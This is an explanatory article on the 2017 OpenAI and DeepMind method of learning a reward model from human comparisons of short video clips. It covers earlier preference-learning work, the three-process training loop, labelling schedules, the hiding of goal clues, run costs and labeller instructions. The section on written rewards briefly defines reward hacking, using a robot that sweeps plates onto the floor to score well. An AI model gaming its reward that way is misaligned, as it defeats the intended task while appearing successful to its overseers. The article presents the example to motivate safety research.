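# Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences: the OpenAI and DeepMind work on learning reward from pairwise comparisons

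## Why learn a reward from comparisons

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains an artificial agent without a programmed measure of success. People watch pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip. A neural network learns from their choices how to score behaviour, and the agent trains to raise its score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), from the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with experiments on simulated robots and Atari video games. Several of them later helped apply the idea to language models. Little of the general approach was new. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one, so researchers had been teaching small programs by approval and by ranking since at least 2009.

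### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to play a game or steer a machine. At each step, it receives an observation from its environment and sends back an action.

In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. The observation is the car's position and velocity, and the action is a push left, a push right or no push. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from an observation, such as "always push in the direction of travel". A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in a run, and a clip is a short stretch of a trajectory shown as video.

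After each action the environment also returns a number, the reward. In Mountain Car this is usually −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, so a quick climb loses less than a slow one. The agent's aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37 percent of the same reward now. The learning algorithm tries actions and shifts the policy towards those that led to more reward. This is hard because the reward often arrives long after the action that led to it. The car, for example, has to roll backwards, away from the goal, before it can get over the hill, but it gets no reward for rolling backwards.

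Two numbers describe the car completely, so a simple formula over a few hand-picked features can serve as its policy. But an Atari frame has tens of thousands of pixels, and nobody can list in advance which combinations of them matter. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks with several layers, which learn their own features during training but need a great deal of experience to do so. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that an agent may need millions of samples to play one video game well.

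### Written rewards, demonstrations and ratings

The reward for Mountain Car takes one line of code. It is harder to write one for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, which are examples from Christiano and colleagues. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and no sensor directly measures whether a table is clean or an egg is scrambled. If a designer instead rewards the robot for every object that leaves the table, sweeping the plates onto the floor scores as high as carrying them to the sink. Researchers call this reward hacking: behaviour that scores high on the reward given to the agent but fails the intended task. Even when a hand-written reward works, it can be slow to produce. The team spent two hours writing one for a simulated backflip, and according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the result was a lot less elegant than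 the flip they taught by comparisons.

A person who can do the task could instead demonstrate it to the agent. In imitation learning, the agent copies the demonstrated actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward that would explain the demonstration, then trains on that reward. Both methods need a demonstrator, but people cannot readily control a robot with many joints and a shape very unlike their own. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of simulated helicopter flight, where a person would have to become an expert pilot before teaching the agent.

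Demonstrating the desired behavior is even harder with swarms of small robots. The designer knows what the swarm should achieve but often doesn't know what each robot should do, so they couldn't demonstrate it even with perfect controls.

It is easier for a person to judge how well a task is done than to do it. Learning from judgments may also produce better results, since an agent that copies a mediocre player is learning from mediocre play. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people trained an agent by feedback alone, and the agent became better at the task than its trainers were when they attempted it themselves.

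Reinforcement learning could in principle use a person's grade for every step as the reward, in place of a game score, but the grading would take too long. Deep reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and grading a thousand hours would take one person 25 working weeks, all for one agent learning one task. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude. A learned reward can achieve this because the person judges only a small sample of behaviour, and a model fitted to those judgements scores the rest.

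Choosing between two pieces of behaviour requires no fixed scale, whereas grades can drift as the grader's standards change. Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same move earns less praise later. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

### Teaching by approval and by ranking, 2009 to 2016

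Knox and Stone's system, TAMER, asked people for approval in real time. The trainer watched the agent and pressed one of two keys, for good or bad. The agent used these signals to fit a linear model $\hat{H}(s,a)$, a weighted sum of features that predicts the trainer's reaction to action $a$ in situation $s$, and then took the action with the highest prediction. The agent did not add up future approval, because it relied on the trainer to look ahead. A person who understands Mountain Car can approve of the backward roll as it happens, which removes much of the problem of delayed reward.

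In the TAMER experiments, nine people trained agents to play Tetris and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. Tetris moved slowly enough for them to judge each placement. Mountain Car took an action about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds before it. By their third game, the Tetris agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most of the TAMER trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they believed they could not get the agent to play any better.

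This is evidence that lay people can teach a program by judging it, but it also reflects how small the tasks were. A trainer can sit through five games of Tetris, but not the thousands of hours of play needed to train a good Atari policy.

Rankings came in with the swarm robots. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, had a robot perform a complete demonstration, which an expert then ranked against earlier ones. To learn from the rankings they needed a description of behaviour that didn't depend on expert knowledge. They clustered the robot's own sensor and motor readings into typical situations and described each demonstration by a vector $\mathbf{u}$, the fraction of time the robot spent in each situation. The score of a demonstration was linear, $\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle$, with one weight per situation. Whenever the expert ranked $\mathbf{u}_b$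 above $\mathbf{u}_a$, the fitting procedure looked for weights with

$$\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}_b \rangle - \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}_a \rangle \geq 1 - \xi,$$

where $\xi \geq 0$ measures how far the weights fall short of the required margin. The procedure kept both the shortfalls and the weights small. In simulation, a robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors reached the far end of a maze after 39 demonstrations on average. A search that used the rankings directly, with no learned score, needed 140. That is a good argument for learning a score, since the robot could discard hopeless candidates without bothering the expert. The expert, however, was a program that preferred whichever robot got closer to the goal or arrived sooner.

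The next step was to choose the demonstrations more cleverly. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, considered all the weight vectors that agreed with the rankings so far and looked for the new demonstration $\mathbf{u}$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\max\left(\langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u} \rangle, \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{u}^* \rangle\right)\right],$$

where $\mathbf{u}^*$ is the best demonstration to date. A candidate does well on this measure if there is a decent chance that the expert will like it much more than the current favourite. (The exact quantity was too expensive to compute, so the algorithm used an approximation.) They tried it on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the agent sets the drug dose over twelve months to keep down both the tumour and the toxicity. On both problems it took about 15 rankings to catch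 up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had started with an expert's demonstration in hand. A program again supplied the preferences.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) modeled the mistakes people make when comparing demonstrations. Its simulated user always ranked two demonstrations correctly when they differed by more than some threshold. Below that threshold, the user erred more often the closer the two were, and chose at random when they were equal. In the experiments, the user made more mistakes when the learning program's estimate of the user's competence was too low, because the program then learned more slowly and kept showing poor demonstrations that were hard to tell apart. The tasks were small. It took two interactions to balance a pole on a cart, about 15 to keep a bicycle upright, 30 for a grid of 25 cells, and 10 to bring a Nao humanoid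 robot to a target pose in a problem with 13 states.

All three of these systems made the user judge whole demonstrations, which in the maze ran to 2,000 time steps. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, argued that short excerpts are easier to assess. Their queries showed two trajectories from the same starting state, each ten steps long in most tasks and 300 steps, or only a few seconds, in the bicycle task. The 2017 team later asked people a similar question.

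What Wilson and colleagues learned from the answers was quite different, though. They had no reward at all. They assumed that the expert has a target policy $\theta^*$ in mind and prefers the excerpt that looks more like it. If $d(\xi, \theta^*)$ is the expected distance between excerpt $\xi$ and what the target policy would have done from the same start, the probability of preferring $\xi_i$ to $\xi_j$ is

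$$\Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_j, \theta^*) - d(\xi_i, \theta^*)}{\sigma}\right),$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ the amount of noise in the answers. The learner then inferred which policies could plausibly be the target. Four standard benchmark problems served as the test, with an automated expert that compared excerpts against a target policy designed by hand. The method also needed a simulator that could start from any chosen state. For a complicated robot that is a lot to ask, because most states picked at random are ones the robot could never get into.

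Johannes Fürnkranz and co-workers (2012) used a medical example, in which a conventional reward requires the designer to assign a number to a patient's death. One simulated cancer trial had used −60. Akrour and colleagues point out that such a number is fairly arbitrary, and that only trial and error shows how it affects the resulting policy. Fürnkranz's group replaced these numbers with rankings. Their program tried each available action in a given state, followed the current policy to the end of the run, and ranked the actions by how the runs turned out. Wilson and colleagues observe that an early version of this work did not question a person and still relied on a known reward to rank the actions.

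By 2016, the evidence for learning from preferences was encouraging but thin. TAMER used real trainers, but only on small tasks and without comparisons. Nearly all of the preference experiments replaced the person with a program that followed a fixed rule and so never got bored or misread the screen. The learned scores were also simple. Christiano and colleagues describe the 2012 and 2014 systems from Akrour's group as linear in hand-coded features, on problems with at most four degrees of freedom. "Hand-coded" is not quite accurate for the 2012 system, which found its features by clustering. Even so, a weighted sum of time spent in various situations could not capture an Atari game, where the same few pixels can be harmless or fatal depending on where they appear.

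### The aims of the 2017 collaboration

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on the project at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Both laboratories presented the work as safety research. OpenAI described removing the need for people to write goal functions as a step towards safe AI, because using a simple proxy for a complex goal, or getting the goal slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) gave the same reason in *Learning through human feedback* and added that a person who keeps reviewing the agent while it learns can spot and correct bad behaviour. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano and Amodei co-wrote with others in 2016, among the sources of concern about a mismatch between human values and the objectives of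 reinforcement learning systems.

Christiano and colleagues set four requirements for a solution. It should

1. work on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour without necessarily being able to demonstrate it,
2. let non-expert users teach the agent,
3. scale to large problems, and
4. be economical with the user's feedback.

Larger problems take more experience, and if the human feedback required grows in proportion, the method is useless on the tasks that need it. Comparing short clips was part of the solution. The 2017 experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as those of Akrour's group but less than ten times as much human time, because a clip of a second or two is much quicker to judge than a whole trajectory.

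The method depends on people recognising good behaviour. OpenAI conceded that the algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. An evaluator who doesn't understand the task will teach the algorithm the wrong behaviour, even if it needs few comparisons.

To test the method, the team used standard benchmarks that already had a programmed reward. They hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure how well the agent did. The reason for wanting such a method is to teach behaviours that have no programmed reward. For these, the team could only describe the goal in words, have a person judge the clips, and look at what the agent learned to do.

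## The training loop of 2017

The 2017 system trains two neural networks at the same time, the policy and a reward model that predicts the reward for each step the agent takes. Neither is useful at first. As people answer more comparisons, the reward model gets better at scoring behaviour. The policy improves by training on those scores, which gives people better behaviour to compare.

### Three processes at once

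Christiano and colleagues divided the work among three processes:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total predicted reward. The resulting trajectories go to process 2.
2. A program cuts short clips out of the trajectories and shows them in pairs to a labeller. The labeller's answers go to process 3.
3. A training program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far. The updated parameters of the reward model go back to process 1.

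The processes run asynchronously, so the agent keeps playing while the labeller decides. An Atari run took about a day and covered 50 million steps, or nearly 600 steps a second. In the roughly four seconds a person needs for one comparison, the agent plays about two and a half minutes of game time.

Suppose the game is BeamRider, in which the player shoots at enemy ships. In one clip, 25 steps (1.7 seconds) long, the agent destroys a ship. In another, an enemy hits the agent. The labeller picks the first clip, and the program stores both clips and the answer. The training program then adjusts the reward model so that the predicted rewards in the first clip add up to more than those in the second, and process 1 receives the new parameters. The next time the agent destroys a ship, it earns a slightly higher reward, and the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to the shot a little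 more likely. Later clips therefore show more shooting, and the labeller can begin to compare how well the agent shoots.

The labeller judges only what happens in the clip. The learning algorithm accounts for later steps by adding up their predicted rewards, which the TAMER agents of 2009 did not do.

Leike and colleagues estimate that a person has to review about 0.1 percent of the agent's behaviour. For an Atari run with 5,500 comparisons, the share is higher, at about 0.55 percent (11,000 clips of 25 steps each, out of 50 million steps).

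Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) describes rebuilding the system as a side project. Much of the difficulty lay in connecting the processes. In Rahtz's code, the playing process sends a new clip to the labelling program only if the queue between them is empty, and otherwise discards it. The labelling program waits until it can pass an answer on, so every answer reaches the reward model. This makes sense because new clips take very little effort to generate, while a person needs several seconds to give each answer.

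### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward. Here the reward model changes during training, so the same action in the same situation can earn a high predicted reward early in the run and a low one later. Christiano and colleagues wanted learning algorithms that could cope with this, so they chose policy gradient methods, which directly shift the policy's action probabilities towards actions that have led to more reward.

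For Atari they used advantage actor-critic, or A2C, a synchronous version of an algorithm from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The actor is the policy. The critic is an estimate $V(s)$ of the total future reward that the agent can expect from situation $s$. After every $n$ steps, the algorithm works out how much better things went than the critic expected:

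$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i \hat{r}_{t+i} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the predicted reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The algorithm makes the action at step $t$ more likely if the advantage $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The 2017 team set $n = 5$ and ran sixteen copies of the game in parallel, so each update used 80 steps of play, which the algorithm then discarded.

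A2C suits a changing reward because it trains on recent experience. Other deep reinforcement learning systems, such as DeepMind's earlier Atari player DQN, kept a large store of past experience and trained on random samples from it. This keeps the training data varied, but with a learned reward, each stored step would carry a score from an outdated reward model. A2C gets its variety from parallel games instead. There is still some lag because its critic also learned from earlier rewards, but A2C never trains on a score from thousands of updates ago. A store can work if the system rescores old experience whenever the reward model changes. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a later algorithm, PEBBLE, that does this.

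For the simulated robots the team used an algorithm from Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, known as TRPO. It uses data from the old policy to estimate how well a new policy would do. The estimate is only reliable if the two behave alike, so TRPO limits how far each update can go:

$$\max_{\theta} \; L_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta_{\text{old}}, \theta) \leq \delta$$

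$L$ is the estimated performance of the policy with parameters $\theta$. $\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\delta$ is its upper limit. The policies within this limit form the "trust region".

The limit also helps the agent to explore. An untrained policy tries all sorts of actions, and small updates stop it from narrowing down too quickly. Christiano and colleagues worried that this would not be enough with a changing reward. By the time the reward model can recognise a good gait, the policy may have settled on a bad one and more or less stopped trying anything else. They therefore added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action spread out. The entropy of a policy in situation $s$ is

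$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the actions are continuous, as they are for the robots. With two equally likely actions, $H$ is about 0.69. If the policy picks one of them 99 percent of the time, $H$ drops to about 0.06. The bonus was 0.01 times the entropy on every robot task except the swimmer, where it was 0.001. This was the only setting of the learning algorithms that the team changed from values known to work with ordinary rewards. A2C already came with an entropy bonus, which Mnih and colleagues had found useful for keeping the policy from settling too early on a poor routine.

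The predicted rewards also need rescaling before the policy trains on them, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward and so can't determine where zero should be. If the reward model added 10 to the reward of every step, two clips of 25 steps would each gain 250, and the predicted preferences would stay the same. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero and scaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. They considered the scale arbitrary as well, but it affects the learning algorithm. Doubling every reward would roughly double the size of A2C's policy updates and halve the relative weight of the entropy bonus. Fixing the scale at 0.05 let the team use the same learning rate and entropy bonus on Atari as when training on real game scores.

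Mistakes at this step are hard to find. Rahtz's training runs kept failing even though the reward model's accuracy looked fine, and it took a couple of months to trace the problem to the normalisation of the rewards and pixel data.

### When the labels arrive

The first comparisons are between clips of an untrained policy. There were 500 of these on Atari, and on the robots they made up 25 percent of the total, or 175 in a run with 700. On Atari, the team trained the reward model on these comparisons for 200 passes before the policy began to learn. A policy that trains on the output of an untrained reward model might pick up bad behaviour that it never unlearns. The three processes therefore run together only after this opening phase. In *rl-teacher*, an open-source implementation, the agent pauses until a person has answered the opening batch.

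From then on the labelling rate falls. On Atari, the number of comparisons per million frames, after $T$ frames of training, is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}.$$

This equals 1 at the start. After 5 million frames it is 5,000,000/10,000,000, or one half, so the labeller answers half as many comparisons per million frames as at the beginning. After 45 million frames it is one tenth. In practice the team lowered the rate in steps, once every 5 million frames. The robot schedule has the same form, with 2,000,000 in place of 5,000,000.

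If the Atari rate followed the formula exactly, and one frame counted as one step, half of the 5,000 comparisons that follow the opening batch would arrive within the first 12 million of the 50 million steps. The early comparisons give the policy a decent reward to start from. Later ones are needed because the agent reaches situations it could not reach before, and the reward model can learn about them only from new comparisons.

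Real people worked at uneven rates, so they followed the schedule only approximately. Christiano and colleagues attribute the irregular progress of Hopper, a simulated robot, to a contractor who deviated from the schedule.

Later evidence suggests that the exact schedule matters little. Lee and colleagues compared falling, rising and constant rates with the same total number of comparisons, and found no big gain from varying the rate in most of their tasks. They used PEBBLE and a simulated labeller that never made mistakes, so the finding may not carry over fully to the 2017 system. But Rahtz's reproduction, which was much closer to the original, also used a constant rate, and it learned Pong from simulated answers and learned to drive alongside other cars in the racing game Enduro from human ones.

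On Atari, the reward model trained only on a buffer of the latest 3,000 comparisons, which it cycled through repeatedly. It processed about one comparison for every ten steps the agent took, so a pass through a full buffer took about 30,000 steps, or less than a minute. The team limited the buffer to give new comparisons enough weight, since they may show behaviour quite unlike anything in the old ones. Using all 5,500 comparisons would have given each new one little more than half as much weight. By the end of a run, the buffer had dropped the oldest 2,500, including all 500 from the untrained policy. Without these examples, the reward model could get worse at scoring very bad play, but the team did not report testing this.

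### Removing clues to the goal

The benchmark tasks contained clues to the goal besides the programmed reward, so hiding that reward did not ensure that the agent learned its goal from the comparisons. Most obviously, Atari games show the score on the screen. A reward model could learn to use the score alone, so Christiano and colleagues covered the score area with black in all seven games. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

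The end of an episode is a subtler clue. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. An agent whose predicted rewards are mostly positive loses all future reward by falling, so it will learn to stay upright even if no labeller has ever judged a fall. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation-learning algorithms, notes that an algorithm can solve two common test problems by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Mountain Car ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so any constant negative reward will teach the agent to get there quickly. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward will teach it to keep the pole up.

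In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) turned this into a diagnostic test with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or to the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in tendency to end episodes early does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version, even if it has learned nothing about the task.

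Christiano and colleagues removed episode endings altogether. A robot that falls over stays in the episode, and the true reward now includes a penalty for falling. The agent never receives this penalty directly and has to learn from comparisons that falling is bad. On Atari, the game still restarts when it is over, but the agent gets no signal that it has lost a life or that the game has ended. From its side there is one continuous game. For the simulated labeller, the team replaced the end of a game with a penalty in every game except Pong. (The paper's appendix is not entirely consistent about this, as its list of standard Atari settings still includes one that ends an episode whenever the agent loses a life.)

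Removing episode endings also makes it safe to shift the average reward to zero. If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the agent could end an episode early, the same shift might lead it to stop when it would otherwise have continued.

The true reward in the standard robot tasks includes a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Labellers could not see these forces in a video, so the team removed the penalty.

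These precautions make the 2017 results more convincing than results on the unmodified tasks would have been. The imitation library now enforces one of them by default, allowing this method to run only on tasks with fixed-length episodes.

### What a run cost

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of an Atari run. A rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about \$700 a month, and training took about a day, so the computing came to about \$25. Answering 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, or about \$36 at the US minimum wage. At the same wage, having someone grade all 50 million steps, more than 900 hours of play, would have cost about \$6,700.

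They concluded that further savings on human feedback would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as the labour. By their figures, even free labels would only have cut the bill from \$61 to \$25. The conference version of the paper contains neither the estimate nor the conclusion. But Leike and colleagues, half of the same team, said in their own announcement that several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task was still too many for real-world problems.

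The estimate is reasonable only for one successful run with labellers on minimum wage. Rahtz spent about \$850 on computing over eight months, partly because a setup that worked once could fail two times out of three when repeated. When Rahtz trained the Enduro agent, labelling speed was the main bottleneck. It took about an hour to collect the first 500 answers, half an hour to train the reward model on them, and another hour to train the policy while answering more.

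Labour costs much more when the task requires experts. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling for leading AI developers in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for the final training runs of their top models. This ratio is rough because it relies on estimates of labelling companies' revenue, covers many kinds of human data besides pairwise comparisons, and leaves out the computing for earlier experiments. For SkyRL-SQL, a model trained to write database queries, they estimate that the 600 expert annotations cost about \$60,000, assuming \$100 each, while the computing cost \$360.

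## What the labeller sees and answers

A labeller in the 2017 experiments compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, judging each time in which clip better things happened. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average, so each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The agent had no other information about its goal, so the results depended heavily on how the team worded the question and what a person could make out in a clip.

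### Two clips, four answers

The labeller sees two clips side by side, each lasting between one and two seconds. For the robots, Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. A screenshot published by Leike and colleagues shows two clips of Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops from block to block to change their colour, above four buttons: "Left is better", "Right is better", "It's a tie" and "Can't tell". The labeller can answer faster with the arrow keys.

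The system stores an answer as a triple $(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)$, where $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and $\mu$ is a pair of numbers recording the labeller's preference between them. "Left" is stored as (1, 0), "right" as (0, 1) and a tie as (0.5, 0.5). If the labeller can't tell, the system discards the pair of clips.

A tie is evidence that the two clips deserve about the same total reward. A labeller who answers "can't tell" doesn't know what is going on, so storing that answer as half and half would teach the reward model, without evidence, that the clips are equally good. In the pendulum task, the team expected many ties because the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers because it had gone off the side of the screen. On Atari, they asked people to save "can't tell" for real confusion.

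The two clips usually start from different situations, unlike the excerpts that Wilson and colleagues used in 2012. One clip might open with the robot in mid-stride and the other with it flat on the ground. If the labeller prefers the first clip, the reason could be how the robot moved or its better starting position. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this makes the answers harder to interpret.

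### Instructions to the contractors

Most of the labellers were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. Before labelling an Atari game they had to play it for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. They were to judge only what happened in the clip and ignore how the agent had got there, how many lives it had left and what level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to count that as average play. They were to treat a clip as definitely bad if it might show the agent dying, even for one frame.

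Labellers should ignore what might happen after the clip because the learning algorithm already accounts for later steps. If they gave credit for a goal that the agent looked about to score, the reward model would learn to assign reward to the promising position, and the agent would then be rewarded again for the goal itself.

Labellers received short but specific instructions for each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and moving left was worse than not moving at all. If two clips were roughly tied on that, the labeller was to prefer the one in which the centre was higher. These instructions are already close to a program that rewards speed to the right and adds a small bonus for height.

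Labellers comparing clips of Ant, a four-legged robot, were told to look first at whether it was standing upright and, failing that, at how high its centre was. Speed to the right only broke ties. The wording seems to have mattered, since Ant learned much better from human answers than from the simulated labeller, and Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the instruction about standing upright. The programmed reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

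The Atari instructions ranked events by importance. In BeamRider, shooting an enemy ship was good and getting shot was very bad, so labellers knew how to judge a clip that contained both. In Enduro, they were to favour passing as many cars as possible and not being passed. A second version of the Enduro instructions, used with the same game and interface, set a different task by changing one sentence. It asked for the agent to stay level with the other cars, with an empty road also acceptable.

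On the benchmark tasks, the team had already specified the goal in English, and the labellers only had to recognise it on the screen. That is a smaller achievement than finding out what people want, but it is useful because "standing upright" is much easier to say and to see than to express in joint angles.

Later studies have used the same format. *S-EPOA* (2024) used clips of 1.5 seconds and told labellers judging a running robot to prioritise standing upright over speed. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers chose with the left and right arrow keys and tried to avoid calling a pair equal. The screen also showed each clip's total true reward to help with ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a clip with a high total can look clumsy. Other studies, such as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models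 for RLHF* (2025), have changed the question itself to see how the answers change.

### Comparisons against scores

The team asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because people's comparisons were more consistent. The difference was greatest on the robot tasks and on new behaviours such as the backflip.

Better measurements come from Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, who ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each had 100 participants, and chance decided whether a participant gave a number for every item or picked the larger of two. To make the results comparable, the researchers turned the numbers into comparisons afterwards. Five of the tasks had correct answers:

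| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |

The other two tasks, judging advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, but people disagreed slightly less when comparing items than when scoring them. If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads, the two error columns should be about the same, but they clearly differ. The time savings are less impressive than they look, since two items need two scores but only one comparison.

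A comparison also says less. It carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, while a score from 0 to 100 could carry more than six. Shah and colleagues therefore worked out how accurately each kind of answer lets one estimate the quality of $d$ items from $n$ answers. For scores, the expected squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n},$$

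where $\sigma$ is the noise in a single answer. The error for comparisons depends on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, but has its own noise level and an extra factor for how far apart the items are. Comparisons therefore win only if they are sufficiently less noisy. The practical advice is to try both on a few items with known answers before choosing.

To test the form of the answer separately from human consistency, Christiano and colleagues used a simulated labeller. In one version it compared clips as usual. In the other it gave the exact total of the true reward in each clip, and the reward model learned to predict these totals by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though the totals contain more information and no mistakes. On Atari the two differed widely in individual games, but neither was consistently ahead.

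The likely explanation is the scale of the rewards. Suppose a robot twitching on the floor earns a total of 1 in a clip and a running robot earns 100. A prediction that is 10 percent off adds 0.01 to the squared error for the first clip and 100 for the second. Training therefore mostly improves the reward model's predictions for running clips and does little to capture the small differences between bad attempts, which an agent needs when it starts out. With comparisons, a choice between two twitching robots can affect training as much as a choice between two running ones. On Atari the team had clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign, and the problem mostly went away. They couldn't do this for the robots, because the relative size of the rewards matters there.

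A drawback of comparisons is that they don't record how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a pair of clips with rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn how much these two gaps differ only if its training data happens to include pairs involving the rewards in between.

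Later work makes the advantage of comparisons look less general. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback, including comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10, on ten control tasks. Other kinds matched or beat comparisons across the tasks. The best results generally came from judgements about whole clusters of similar situations, which would be hard to collect from real people. Simulated feedback also can't show whether people are more consistent when they compare.

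*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) used real ratings from eight people. They often rated two runs differently when the true rewards were about the same, either because their standards shifted or because they cared about something the true reward leaves out. Yet agents trained on these ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. So human ratings are usable if the learning method can handle their noise. The best remaining argument for comparisons is that they are easier for people to give.

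### How long a clip should be

The shortest possible clip is a single frame. When Christiano and colleagues tried this on the robots, performance changed a great deal, and they estimated that matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. (They did not run the test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input.)

In games where points are rare, comparing clips produces fewer ties than comparing single steps. Suppose the agent scores on 2 percent of steps, independently of what happened before. Two single steps would both be scoreless 96 percent of the time, and a labeller who judged by points alone would have to call a tie. With two clips of 25 steps, the figure drops to 36 percent. The team's simulated labeller did produce many ties in games with sparse rewards, but because it compared clips, ties never made up a large majority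 of its answers.

Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, because a single answer covers the whole clip and doesn't identify which moment decided it. (Later robot systems instead let people mark or sketch the reward within one episode.) Clip length also affected how long people took to answer. With very short clips, they took a while just to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with the length of the clip. The team tried to pick the shortest clip length in this second range. If every clip up to 1.5 seconds took four seconds to judge, for example, cutting a 1.5-second clip to half a second would save no time and lose two thirds of the footage. Lengthening it would take more time and still yield only one choice.

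Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, have since derived a similar trade-off for an algorithm that learns from comparisons of clips without a reward model. If a labeller watches $N$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps each, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the error in estimating how good the policy is stays below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

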